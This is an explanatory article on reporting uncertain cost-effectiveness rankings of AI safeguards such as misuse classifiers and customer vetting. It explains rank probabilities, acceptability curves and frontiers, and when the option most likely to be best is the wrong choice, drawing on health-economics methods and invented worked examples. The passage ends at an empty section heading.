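# Reporting Uncertain Rankings of AI Safeguards: Probability of Best, Acceptability Curves and Their Alternatives

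## What does a single cost-effectiveness figure for an AI safeguard leave out?

An AI safeguard is a measure that lowers the expected harm from an AI system. Some safeguards are software, such as a misuse classifier, which is a second model that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Others are procedures, such as vetting customers before they get access to a powerful model. All of them have drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that content filters need extra computing power and that stronger safeguards can make a system less useful. It also finds little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of general-purpose AI.

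A developer has limited engineering time and can tolerate only so many wrongly refused requests, so it has to choose among safeguards. A regulator considering whether to make a safeguard compulsory faces a similar choice, though someone else would pay for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists ranking risk-reduction efforts among the ordinary purposes of risk management, because a ranking helps an organisation decide where to put its resources. In medicine, where such rankings have a long history, analysts usually compare a treatment's cost with its effect and publish one figure. Analysts of AI safeguards can do the same by reporting a safeguard's cost in dollars per incident averted.

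### Risk models, safety cases and harm averted

Analysts estimate a safeguard's effect with a risk model, which explicitly calculates expected harm from the frequency, success and severity of harmful events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which traces the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. The cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) have four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attack. With invented numbers, 50 groups making 20 attempts a year each, with a 1% chance of success and $300,000 of damage per success, give an expected harm of $3 million a year.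 A classifier would reduce that harm by lowering the chance of success, and vetting would reduce it by lowering the number of attackers.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk model's output can serve as evidence in a safety case, but Touzet and colleagues warn against treating the model and the case as equivalent. The writer of a safety case looks for the least evidence that would credibly support the claim of safety, and doesn't need to map every route to harm.

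In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a developer pays people, called a red team, to try to get past its safeguards. The developer records how long this takes, converts the effort into an estimate of risk, and checks that the estimate stays below a threshold. Each set of safeguards either passes or fails, so the result gives the developer no reason to prefer one of two sets that both pass.

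Calculating a safeguard's cost-effectiveness requires the harm it averts, which is the expected harm without the safeguard minus the expected harm with it. Clymer and colleagues estimate both quantities and suggest expected deaths per year or financial damage as possible units. But their final result compares the risk from the safeguarded assistant with the risk if the assistant had never been released. Suppose there would be 10 incidents a year without the assistant, 30 if it were released without safeguards, and 12 if it were released with them. The safeguards avert 18 incidents a year, which is the number to compare with their cost, while the safeguarded assistant adds 2, which is the number to compare with a threshold.

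### The ratio and the net benefit

The cost-effectiveness ratio is the cost of a safeguard divided by the harm it averts. To judge whether a ratio is good, a decision maker needs a willingness to pay, written λ: the most they would spend to avert one unit of harm. With λ in hand they can also calculate the net benefit,

net benefit = λ × harm averted − cost,

which is in money and is positive whenever the safeguard is worth more than it costs. The two measures agree on whether a single harm-reducing safeguard is worth having. They can disagree about which of two safeguards is better.

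Take a keyword blocklist and a round-the-clock monitoring team, and suppose that the developer will adopt only one of them.

| | Cost | Incidents averted | Cost per incident averted | Net benefit, λ = $2 million | Net benefit, λ = $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | $1 million | 5 | $200,000 | $9 million | $1 million |
| Monitoring team | $20 million | 40 | $500,000 | $60 million | −$4 million |

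The blocklist has the better ratio at every λ, because the ratio doesn't depend on λ. But a developer who would pay $2 million to avert an incident forgoes $51 million of net benefit by picking the blocklist over the monitoring team. The monitoring team costs $19 million more and averts 35 more incidents, so it has the higher net benefit when λ is above about $543,000 per incident. Health economists call this figure the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. They compare each option with the next cheaper one worth considering, and this method gives the same best option as net benefit does.

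Analysts often skip this comparison. O'Mahony (2020), in *Does Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Really Need to Abandon the Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratio*, cites a review in which nearly a third of the bowel cancer screening studies had failed to make it properly. Even a correct ratio doesn't show scale. At a λ of $2 million, a safeguard that costs $3 million and averts one incident loses $1 million of net benefit, and one that costs $60 million and averts 20 loses $20 million. Both have a ratio of $3 million per incident. O'Mahony points out that a reader who sees only the ratios may think two such options are equally poor value.

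O'Mahony still wants to report the ratio alongside net benefit, and part of the argument applies to AI. An analyst can calculate a ratio before anyone has agreed on λ, and readers can then compare it with whatever λ they think is right. To calculate net benefit, the analyst has to choose λ first, and readers who see only the result may not notice that the choice was extravagant. O'Mahony describes American studies that declared treatments cost-effective at well over $100,000 per year of healthy life gained, where only a closer reading showed that they had assumed a λ of $200,000. For AI safeguards, the obvious precaution is to print λ next to every net benefit and repeat the calculation at several values.

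The case for net benefit is stronger when studying uncertainty. Stinnett and Mullahy (1998), in *Net Health Benefits*, introduced it to health economics because they considered confidence intervals around ratios unsuitable in many situations. If a safeguard may avert almost no harm, the denominator can approach zero and the ratio can grow without limit. If the safeguard may do slight harm, the ratio can turn negative, as it also does for a safeguard that saves money and averts harm. Net benefit instead falls smoothly to minus the cost as the harm averted shrinks to zero.

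### Three kinds of doubt

The discussion so far has treated every number as certain. *Model Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty* (2012), a task force report from two professional societies in health economics and medical decision making, says a model's value lies partly in its point estimate and partly in an honest account of the uncertainty around the estimate and the decision. It separates several sources of uncertainty, three of which matter for ranking safeguards.

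Chance variation is the difference between one event, or one year, and the next. Even if everyone knew that successful attacks occur independently at an average rate of exactly four a year, about one year in eleven would bring one or none, and about one in twenty would bring eight or more. No research would remove this variation. It matters little for a ranking by net benefit, because expected harm already averages over good and bad years, but a developer that a single bad year could ruin may have reasons to consider more than the average.

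Uncertainty about input values means we don't know the true average. The average rate might be four attacks a year, or it might be two or twelve, and nobody has seen enough attacks to know. Better data would narrow the range.

Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model, and more data of the same sort may not reduce it. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a model that treats phishing attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success. Real attackers learn from failed attempts, so the model understates the risk of an eventual breach, however precisely the analyst has measured the success rate. The error also affects any ranking of safeguards based on the model. A blocklist that stops most attempts in the first week may look excellent in this model but mediocre in one that includes learning.

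A rank probability, meaning the share of a model's runs in which an option takes a given place in the ranking, normally covers only uncertainty about input values. It usually comes from probabilistic sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst draws all the uncertain inputs from probability distributions many times and recalculates the result with the same equations. A 90% probability that the monitoring team is the best option therefore makes no allowance for the chance that the model has the wrong form. *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?*, a study of British decisions on cancer drugs, assigns uncertain input values to probabilistic sensitivity analysis and structural assumptions to separate sensitivity analyses. *How Sensitive is Sensitivity Analysis?*, which examines submissions to the Korean authorities, reports that many national guidelines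 are vague about how to handle structural uncertainty.

### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the order

A report can improve on a single figure by printing an interval beside it, such as the range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that the value lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above. If the intervals of two safeguards don't overlap, their order is fairly secure. The order can reverse only if the true value for the safeguard with the lower interval is above that interval, or the true value for the other safeguard is below its own, and the chance of that is at most 10%. Even if the intervals overlap, it may still be possible to tell which safeguard is better.

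An old and a new version of the same filter might cost the same, with the old version stopping 25% of harmful incidents and the new one 30%. The new version is better however many incidents there would be without a filter, because both percentages apply to the same number. It averts 6 incidents rather than 5 if that number is 20 a year, and 60 rather than 50 if it is 200. If the number is between 20 and 200 with 90% probability, the intervals for incidents averted are 5 to 50 for the old version and 6 to 60 for the new one, which overlap almost completely even though the new version is always better.

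Now suppose the filters work against unrelated harms, each with its own unknown baseline of 20 to 200 incidents. The published intervals would be the same as before, but the order would no longer be certain. If both baselines follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the 30% filter has only about a 57% chance of averting more incidents.

The reason is that the order depends on the difference between the two net benefits, and the spread of a difference depends on how its parts move together:

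Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where A and B are the net benefits of the two safeguards, Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. Separate intervals give a reader an idea of the first two terms on the right and none of the third.

For AI safeguards the third term is likely to be large. In a model with the four cyberattack factors above, a classifier and a vetting scheme would share the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack, and most of the uncertainty about either safeguard may lie in those shared inputs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) has one such dominant input. The paper calculates how much of the public's exposure to a model could remain if expected harm is to fall below $1 billion. Its central estimate of harm is $67.9 billion, so the answer is about 1.5%. But the calculation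 scales with a $500 billion baseline whose 90% interval spans an order of magnitude, so the paper widens its answer to a range from a few tenths of a percent to a few percent. Anyone who used such a model to compare two safeguards would multiply both by the same baseline, so an error in it would move both estimates in the same direction.

A shared input can also determine which safeguard ranks higher, because it can affect the two by different amounts. The new version of the filter might cost $10 million more than the old one, with λ at $2 million. It averts an extra 5% of incidents, so it would repay its extra cost only if there would otherwise be more than 100 incidents a year. With the lognormal baseline, the probability of that is about 26%. An analyst can't get this probability, or the certainty in the equal-cost case, from two separate intervals. The analyst has to calculate results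 for both safeguards from the same draw of the inputs, compare them, and repeat this for many draws.

Medical statisticians have for years reported such comparisons as rank probabilities or as acceptability curves, which plot each option's chance of being best against λ. However, Epstein (2019) noted that full rank probabilities had not yet been used in economic evaluation. When the order of AI safeguards is uncertain, an analyst could show a decision maker one of these displays, look for a summary with a different emphasis, or keep publishing one figure per safeguard.

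## How are uncertain inputs turned into rank probabilities and an acceptability curve?

The simplest way to test an uncertain ranking is to change one input of the model at a time. An analyst might double the number of attackers, see whether the order of the safeguards changes, restore the number and then halve the damage per attack. This finds the inputs that matter most, but it doesn't show how likely the order is to change. Al (2001) points out in *Evaluating health care technologies* that the extreme values in such a test are often less likely than the central estimate, which the test doesn't take into account. The test also misses cases in which several inputs are moderately wrong at once.

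Probabilistic sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain inputs together, in thousands of random draws. Each draw produces a ranking of the safeguards, and the share of draws in which a safeguard takes a given place is its probability of that rank. Repeating this at different values of λ, the willingness to pay, gives the acceptability curve, which plots each safeguard's probability of ranking first against λ.

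### Choosing distributions for the inputs

The 2026 manual from NICE, the institute that evaluates treatments for the health service in England, requires analysts to justify each distribution by the evidence on that input. If data are lacking, they can use formal methods to elicit expert judgement. If several distributions are plausible, they should run a separate analysis with each.

Suppose a red team makes 200 independent attempts to get past a misuse classifier, and 3 succeed. The simplest estimate of the success rate is 1.5%. To get a distribution, the analyst can treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then update on the results with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The result is a beta distribution, a standard choice for unknown proportions. Its mean is about 2%, and there is a 90% chance that the rate lies between about 0.7% and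 3.8%. With 30 successes in 2,000 attempts, that range would narrow to about 1.1% to 2.0%.

This distribution describes uncertainty about the average success rate and leaves out chance variation from one attempt to the next. It also assumes that real attackers succeed as often as the red team does. If they may be more skilled or persistent, the analyst has to widen the distribution, but can't work out how far from the 200 attempts.

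The next step is to decide which inputs move together, because ignoring a correlation can distort the mean as well as the spread. For example, attackers might be equally likely to be amateurs, who succeed in 1% of attempts and do $100,000 of damage per success, or professionals, who succeed in 3% and do $500,000. The expected damage per attempt is $1,000 from amateurs and $15,000 from professionals, which averages $8,000. An analyst who drew the success rate and the damage separately would sometimes combine an amateur's success rate with a professional's damage, and would get an average of only $6,000. Multiplying the average success rate of 2% by the average damage of $300,000 gives the same wrong answer.

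A misuse classifier's catch rate and false refusal rate are also correlated, because a classifier can usually catch more harmful requests if the developer lets it refuse more harmless ones. Medical tests have the same trade-off between the share of sick people they detect and the share of healthy people they clear. NICE treats these two figures as a special case, for which separate estimates with separate distributions are usually inappropriate. An analyst who draws a classifier's two rates independently will sometimes simulate one that catches nearly every harmful request and refuses almost no harmless ones, even if no setting of the real classifier can do that. Since false refusals are part of the cost, these draws would make the classifier look better than it is.

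Some inputs also have a known order. A strict setting of a filter stops at least as many attacks as a lenient one, but drawing their rates separately will sometimes put the lenient setting ahead. Keeping a constant gap between the rates prevents this, but assumes they are perfectly correlated, which the evidence may not support. NICE warns against that assumption and against restricting the distributions artificially. One way to avoid both problems is to draw the lenient setting's rate first, then the share of the remaining attacks that the strict setting would stop.

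### Drawing, ranking and counting

In each draw, the analyst calculates the net benefit of every option,

NB_j = λE_j − C_j,

where E_j is the harm that option j averts and C_j is its cost. As with the two versions of the filter, every option has to face the same draw. Doing nothing should be on the list too, with a cost of 0 and no harm averted. The analyst then orders the options from the highest net benefit to the lowest. After n draws, the rank probability is

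P_jr = (number of draws in which option j takes place r) ÷ n.

Epstein points out that a spreadsheet's ranking function can do this. The probability of best is P_j1, the share of draws in which option j comes first.

An invented example makes the count easy to follow. A developer can adopt safeguard A, safeguard B or neither, but not both. Safeguard A costs 1 and averts 5 units of harm whatever happens. Safeguard B costs 2, and its effect depends on the state of the world. In the good state, which has a probability of 0.8, it averts 7 units. In the bad state, which has a probability of 0.2, it averts none, perhaps because attackers have a general way round it. Nobody knows yet which state holds. With λ = 1, the net benefits are:

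| | Cost | Harm averted, good state | Harm averted, bad state | Net benefit, good state | Net benefit, bad state | Mean net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Safeguard B | 2 | 7 | 0 | 5 | −2 | 3.6 |
| No safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the good state the order is B, A, no safeguard. In the bad state it is A, no safeguard, B. The rank probabilities follow directly:

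| | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Safeguard B | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| No safeguard | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Each row adds up to 100% because every option must have a rank, and each column does too because every rank must go to an option. The first column shows that B is probably best. The full table also shows that B is never second, and that whenever it isn't best, it is worse than doing nothing.

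Real tables can have the same pattern. Epstein ranked seven treatments for varicose veins, with λ at £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year. One treatment came first in 33% of draws but finished in the bottom three in 27%. Another came first in only 4%, but both finished in the top three in 63%. Scores such as SUCRA reduce each option's rank probabilities to one number, which hides such differences.

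Epstein warns against treating the places in a ranking as a sequence of treatments to try one after the other. For safeguards, the equivalent mistake would be to adopt the option in first place and then add the one in second. In the example, A's second place means that it is the better substitute if B is unavailable. It doesn't show how much harm A would avert on top of B, because the developer never considered using both.

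The table also doesn't always show what happens if an option drops out. An option that often comes second may be behind different rivals in different draws, so removing one rival moves it into first place only in the draws that rival won. An analyst who has kept the individual draws can delete the option and recount the ranks, but someone who has only the published percentages generally can't.

### How many draws are enough?

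The example needs no simulation, because it has only two states and we know their probabilities. A real risk model may have dozens of continuous inputs, so the analyst has to estimate each rank probability from a finite number of draws. If the draws are independent, the standard error of an estimated probability p is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If someone simulated the example anyway, using 100 draws, the standard error of B's 80% would be 4 percentage points, so results of 76% or 84% would be unsurprising. The standard error would fall to about 1.3 points with 1,000 draws and 0.4 points with 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

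The number of draws matters most when two options are close. If a run of 1,000 draws puts one safeguard first in 52% and its only rival first in 48%, the standard error of each percentage is about 1.6 points, and another run could reverse the lead. With the same split over 40,000 draws, the standard error would be 0.25 points, and another run would be very unlikely to reverse the lead. NICE suggests checking how the variance of the results changes as the number of simulations grows, and running more if it hasn't settled.

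A million simulation draws would estimate B's 80% probability almost perfectly, but only evidence about which state holds could move that probability closer to 100%. A report that prints "80.0%" after a very long simulation may look more authoritative than one that prints "about 80%", but the extra digit reflects more precise sampling, not better knowledge of attackers.

### The acceptability curve and the frontier

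The acceptability curve was introduced to avoid a problem with confidence intervals for ratios. If a treatment's extra cost and extra effect are both normally distributed, their ratio has no finite mean or variance, so the usual formulas don't apply. In *Costs, effects and C/E-ratios alongside a clinical trial*, Van Hout, Al and colleagues (1994) asked how probable it was that the treatment would be acceptable at a given limit on the ratio, rather than what range the ratio fell in.

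Their method plots each possible result as a point on a plane, with the extra effect on the horizontal axis and the extra cost on the vertical. A line through the origin has slope λ, the most the decision maker would pay per unit of effect. The treatment is worth having at every point below the line, where λ times the extra effect exceeds the extra cost. The height of the acceptability curve at λ is the total probability below the line. As λ rises from zero, the line turns from horizontal towards vertical, and the probability below it changes.

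The worked example, which Al reprints, compared 25 sepsis patients on a high dose of the drug anakinra with 25 on a placebo. Survival was 28 percentage points higher with the drug. Excluding the drug itself, which had no price yet, care cost 1,380 guilders more per patient, or about 4,900 guilders per life saved. But the curve reached 95% only at about 42,000 guilders per life saved, so a decision maker who wanted 95% confidence would have had to accept a limit more than eight times the central estimate.

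Van Hout and colleagues could find the probability by integrating the bivariate normal distribution or by simulating points from it and counting. Analysts can now use counting for models of any form. *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve* (2019), from the health economics research organisation OHE, reports that the article had close to 1,000 citations and that the curve had entered official guidelines in Britain and elsewhere. Part of the curve's appeal is that the analyst doesn't have to choose λ. *The probability of cost-effectiveness* (O'Hagan and Stevens, 2002) notes that decision makers are reluctant to commit to an explicit figure. O'Mahony defended the ratio on similar grounds, and the curve keeps that advantage while also showing the uncertainty.

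With two options, one curve is enough, because the other is its mirror image. With three or more, each option has its own curve, and at any λ the heights add up to 100%. In the invented example:

| λ | No safeguard best | A best | B best | Highest mean net benefit | Height of frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | No safeguard | 100% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | A | 100% |
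| 0.5 to 5/3 | 0% | 20% | 80% | A | 20% |
| Above 5/3 | 0% | 20% | 80% | B | 80% |

When λ is below 0.2, neither safeguard is worth its cost in either state, so doing nothing is certain to be best. Safeguard A becomes worth its cost when 5λ exceeds 1. B costs 1 more than A and averts 2 more units in the good state, so it overtakes A there when λ exceeds 0.5. In the bad state B averts nothing, so it is never the best option at any λ. The curves therefore stay at 80% for B and 20% for A above 0.5. They move in steps because the example has only two states. With continuous inputs, the crossing points would vary between draws, so the curves would usually be smooth.

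The last two columns concern the acceptability frontier. At each λ, the frontier shows the probability of best for the option with the highest mean net benefit. Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2001), in *Representing uncertainty*, proposed it as more relevant to decisions than the curves alone and explained how to use the curves with more than two options. B averts 5.6 units on average, 0.6 more than A, for an extra cost of 1, so its mean net benefit is higher only when λ exceeds 1/0.6, or 5/3. The frontier follows A's curve from λ = 0.2 to 5/3 and B's after that. It falls from 100% to 20% at λ = 0.5, where B becomes the option most likely to be best, and jumps to 80% at 5/3, where B's mean net benefit overtakes A's.

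At λ = 1 the frontier is at only 20%, because A has the highest mean but B is more likely to be best. *Optimal Cost Effectiveness Decisions* (Barton, Briggs and Fenwick, 2008) explored this kind of conflict for treatments with different variances and correlations. NICE requires analysts who present acceptability curves to include the frontier and explain it. The rule makes sense because a reader who sees three curves will naturally look for the highest, while the frontier marks the option that is best on average.

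The frontier also gives the decision uncertainty, which NICE defines as the chance that the decision would be different if the true cost-effectiveness of each option were known. For a developer who chooses by the mean, this is 100% minus the height of the frontier. At λ = 1 the developer chooses A, and learning the state would change that choice with 80% probability. Expected loss separately measures how much the developer would gain by changing.

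### Why a curve may start high, fall or stop short of 100%

Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs (2004), in *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*, show that the curve starts at zero, rises smoothly and steadily, and approaches 100% when the new option certainly costs more than the old one and certainly does more good. Textbooks usually draw this special case, and the researchers blame it for several false beliefs about what the curve must look like. They plot several counterexamples.

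At λ = 0, averting harm has no value, so the curve's height is the probability that the option is the cheapest. "No safeguard" costs nothing in the invented example, and its curve starts at 100%. When λ is very large, cost hardly matters, and the height approaches the probability that the option averts the most harm, which is 80% for B. The anakinra trial illustrates both ends when the measure of success is discharge from hospital alive. The drug had about a 40% chance of lowering the cost of care, so its curve starts there. It had about an 82% chance of increasing the number of patients discharged, so the curve doesn't reach 95% at any willingness to pay.

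A curve can also fall. Fenwick, Marshall and colleagues (2006), in *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*, used a trial with 4,060 patients to compare two approaches to atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. One approach controls the heart rate and the other tries to restore the rhythm. They resampled the trial's data 10,000 times. Rate control was cheaper in every resample, by $5,077 on average, so its curve starts at 100%. It also lengthened life slightly on average, but in some resamples it shortened it. As λ rises, those losses count for more, and the curve drops to 99.94% at $50,000 per year of life, 99.42% at $100,000 and eventually 98.3%. (The first of these figures depends on just six unfavourable resamples. Its standard error is about 0.024 percentage points, so another run could easily have put the chance of a mistake at 0.03% or 0.1% instead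 of 0.06%.)

A developer would get a curve of this shape if it considered replacing human reviewers with a cheaper automatic classifier that might miss more attacks. At a low λ, the curve would be near 100% because the saving would outweigh any likely increase in missed attacks. At a high λ, it would approach the probability that the classifier catches at least as many attacks as the reviewers do, which might be well below 50%.

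With more than two options, an option's curve can fall even if its own costs and effects are certain. Safeguard A costs 1 and averts 5 units in both states, yet as λ rises its curve goes from 0% to 100% and then down to 20%, because B becomes the option most likely to be best. Even with two options, a curve can fall and then rise again. In one case plotted by Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs, the new option does less good in some draws and saves little money for the good it gives up, so it stops being acceptable at a fairly low λ. In other draws it does more good at a large extra cost, so it becomes acceptable only at a higher λ. The curve dips between those two values of λ.

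An acceptability curve therefore isn't in general the cumulative distribution of the cost-effectiveness ratio, which would have to rise from 0 to 100% without ever falling. Readers can't treat the values of λ where the curve crosses 5% and 95% as a 90% interval for the ratio. Some curves never cross those levels, and others cross one of them twice.

Flat stretches are just as easy to misread, because the exact value of λ can still matter there. In the invented example, the curves and the other rank probabilities stay constant from λ = 0.5 upwards because the winner in each state stays the same. The margins keep changing, however, so A has a higher mean net benefit than B at λ = 1 (4 versus 3.6) but a lower one at λ = 10 (49 versus 54).

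The curve also doesn't separately show the probability that an option is both cheaper and more effective than its rival. Such an option wins at every λ, so this probability is useful to a decision maker who can't settle on a λ. Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs recommend reporting it alongside the curve, together with the probability that the option is both more expensive and less effective.

### What kind of probability is it?

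B's 80% is a Bayesian probability that expresses how strongly the evidence supports the claim that B has the highest net benefit at the chosen λ. O'Hagan and Stevens advise analysts to add the phrase "based on available evidence", because the figure changes as evidence arrives even though the safeguards stay the same. If a test revealed which state holds, B's probability of best at λ = 1 would become 100% or 0%.

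An acceptability curve is meant to show the probability that the new safeguard is better, given the data, which is what a decision maker wants to know. Statisticians trained in significance tests may misread it as a set of p-values, with 95% as the pass mark. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the safeguards don't differ. For example, if an experiment puts the new safeguard's net benefit $2 million above the old one's, with a standard error of $1.5 million, the one-sided p-value is about 9%. This means that if there were really no difference, an estimate at least this favourable would turn up about 9% of the time.

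To turn a p-value into the probability that the new safeguard is better, the analyst needs a prior, which is a distribution describing how plausible each difference was before the experiment. If every difference was equally plausible, the new safeguard has about a 91% chance of being better, which is 100% minus the p-value of 9%. But a sceptic's prior might be a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of $1 million. With that prior, the same data and the same p-value give only about a 77% chance.

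The equal-plausibility case explains why the two are easy to confuse. Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs note that a plot of one-sided p-values against λ is the mirror image of the acceptability curve. Some software builds the curve from p-values, and *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* justifies this as equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with an uninformative prior.

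That shortcut is of little use for AI safeguards. Inputs based on expert judgement have no repeatable experiment behind them, so there is no p-value to convert. With three or more options, "B is the best" also no longer corresponds to a single test of one difference. So analysts have to defend their priors openly. Even the apparently neutral prior in the red-team example raised the expected success rate from the observed 1.5% to about 2%. With so few successes, a different prior could change the ranking of two closely matched safeguards.

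Another mistake is to read the probability as a success rate. *Cost-effectiveness of Transforaminal epidural steroid injections for patients with ACUTE sciatica*, a trial report, explains a probability of 0.7 by saying that the treatment will be cost-effective "in 70% of cases", which sounds as if 70% of patients would benefit. The share of patients who benefit is a different quantity. O'Hagan and Stevens give an example in which a treatment is better on average although only 41.4% of patients do better with it, because those who gain tend to gain a lot.

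For a safeguard, this confusion could have serious consequences. Suppose a developer installs B in ten products, and the bad state is one in which attackers know a method that defeats B everywhere. B then has an 80% probability of working in all ten products and a 20% probability of failing in all ten, so the developer shouldn't expect it to work in eight and fail in two. Installing B in more products doesn't average out this uncertainty, because all the products share it.

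A probability close to 100% also does not mean that the better option is much better. O'Hagan and Stevens discuss an objection by the statistician Willan, who imagined a very large trial of a treatment with a tiny advantage. The acceptability curve could be at 99%, and policy makers might conclude that the treatment was highly beneficial. A developer with logs of millions of requests could likewise be almost certain that one version of a filter is better than another when the difference is too small to be worth switching.

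## When is the safeguard most likely to be best the wrong one to choose?

At λ = 1 in the invented example, safeguard B has an 80% probability of being the best option, but safeguard A has the higher mean net benefit, 4 against 3.6. B beats A by 1 in the good state and loses to it by 6 in the bad state, so choosing B leaves the developer 0.4 worse off on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4). Probability of best measures how often an option wins but not by how much, so it misleads when an option usually wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot. This could easily happen with a cheap filter that stops slightly more everyday misuse than its rival but fails completely once someone publishes a way around it.

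### The argument for choosing by the mean

Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest mean net benefit, whether or not its lead is statistically significant. The health service can't avoid choosing, because patients will get some treatment while it waits for better data. If a new treatment has the higher mean net benefit and the health service keeps the old one until the new one passes a 95% test, it is choosing the option that looks worse on present evidence. Whether to pay for more research is a separate question, which depends on the cost of the research and the value of a better-informed choice.

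In the earlier experiment, the new safeguard was $2 million ahead of the old one. If every difference was equally plausible beforehand, it had a 91% chance of being better. A developer that requires a 95% chance before switching would keep the old safeguard and forgo $2 million on average. Under the sceptic's prior, the chance falls to 77%, but the new safeguard is still about $0.6 million better on average.

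The same reasoning counts against picking B on the grounds that it wins in 80% of draws. Suppose a developer faces 100 choices like the one between A and B, and the state in each is independent of the others. Choosing A every time yields exactly 400 in total. Although B is likely to win any single choice, choosing it every time yields 360 on average and has only about an 8% chance of beating A's total, because at least 86 of the 100 states would have to be good.

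For the people a safeguard protects, the size of the harm matters, not just whether the best option was chosen. Choosing the safeguard most likely to be best would make sense for someone who gains the same amount from every correct pick, however narrow the win. An entrant in a prediction contest might be in that position, and so might a manager who expects criticism whenever another option turns out to have been better.

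### Risk aversion and decisions that are hard to reverse

Epstein points out that Claxton's rule suits a risk-neutral decision maker, one who values a certain net benefit of 4 the same as a gamble that averages 4. Decision makers sometimes worry about the chance of a bad result, or want to make a provisional decision while more evidence comes in. These are good reasons to consider more than the mean of a single choice, but neither is a general reason to choose the safeguard most likely to be best.

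At λ = 1, A has the higher mean and no risk, so risk aversion only strengthens the case for it. At λ = 10, risk aversion can change the choice. A yields 49 in both states, while B yields 68 in the good state and −2 in the bad one. B has the higher mean, 54, but a risk-averse developer might accept 5 less on average to avoid the risk of −2. That developer would choose A, whose probability of best is 20%, over B, whose probability of best is 80%.

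How much risk aversion is reasonable depends on whether losses average out. A health service makes many decisions about unrelated treatments, so gains from some partly offset losses from others, as in the 100 choices above. An AI developer that installs B in all its products has in effect made one large bet. If losing that bet could cause a disaster, the developer has a stronger case for giving up some mean net benefit to reduce the risk.

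A decision that is hard to reverse needs a longer calculation. Suppose that the costs and benefits in the example recur for two years and that the developer will learn the state after the first year, whichever safeguard it uses. At λ = 10, the possible plans have these mean net benefits:

| Plan | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install B, with no way to remove it | 54 | 54 | 108 |
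| Install A, then use whichever is better | 49 | 64.2 | 113.2 |
| Install B, then use whichever is better | 54 | 64.2 | 118.2 |

The 64.2 is a weighted average of 68 from B in the good state and 49 from A in the bad state. If the developer can remove B, it should start with B. If it can't, it should start with A and wait, even though B has the higher mean in year one and the higher probability of best.

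The opposite can happen when the developer has to use a safeguard to learn about it. At λ = 1, using A for both years yields 8. Suppose only B's performance can reveal the state. Starting with B yields 3.6 in the first year. In the second, the developer keeps B if the state is good and switches to A if it is bad, which yields 4.8 on average. The total is 8.4, so starting with B is better despite its lower first-year mean. Epstein likewise suggests that a health service might fund a promising but uncertain treatment alongside an established one, to learn by doing.

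In all these cases, a risk-neutral developer should still choose by the mean, as long as it calculates that mean for the whole plan. Probability of best doesn't distinguish the cases, because B's is 80% every year in all of them.

### Why correlation and unequal variance produce the conflict

The conflict between A and B arises because B's advantage has a lopsided distribution, with a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss. It can't arise between two options whose net benefits follow a joint normal distribution. Rücker and Schwarzer (2015), in *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods*, give the formula

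P(X is better than Y) = Φ((mean of X − mean of Y) ÷ σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This probability exceeds 50% whenever X has the higher mean. A larger σ brings it closer to 50% but can never bring it below.

With three or more options, even normal distributions can produce the conflict. In *Optimal Cost Effectiveness Decisions*, Barton, Briggs and Fenwick used a template based on multivariate normal distributions to recreate an earlier comparison of several options, then changed the variances and correlations. They found that the option with the highest mean may not be the most likely to be best at any value of λ. They also found that an option can be the most likely to be best while subject to extended dominance, meaning that some mix of two other options would on average do more good for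 the same money. Such an option doesn't have the highest mean at any λ. They concluded that acceptability curves can represent the uncertainty of a decision but shouldn't determine the decision.

In an invented example, an established filter has a net benefit of exactly 10, and two new monitoring systems have mean net benefits of 9.5 and 9.4, each with a standard deviation of 5. If the two systems' results are independent, the filter has only about a 30% probability of being best, and the monitoring systems share the other 70% almost equally. The filter has the highest mean but the lowest probability of being best, because it is best only when both monitoring systems fall below 10.

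Now suppose the two monitoring systems rely on the same untested technique, so that the second is always 0.1 behind the first. The means and standard deviations are the same as before, but the filter's probability of best rises to 54%. The first monitoring system has the other 46% and the second has none. An analyst who treats related safeguards as independent can therefore misidentify the one most likely to be best, even after estimating each one correctly. Plotting the options' costs and effects wouldn't reveal the mistake, because Barton, Briggs and Fenwick found that changing the correlations didn't alter the cost-effectiveness plane.

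### Ranks in a real comparison

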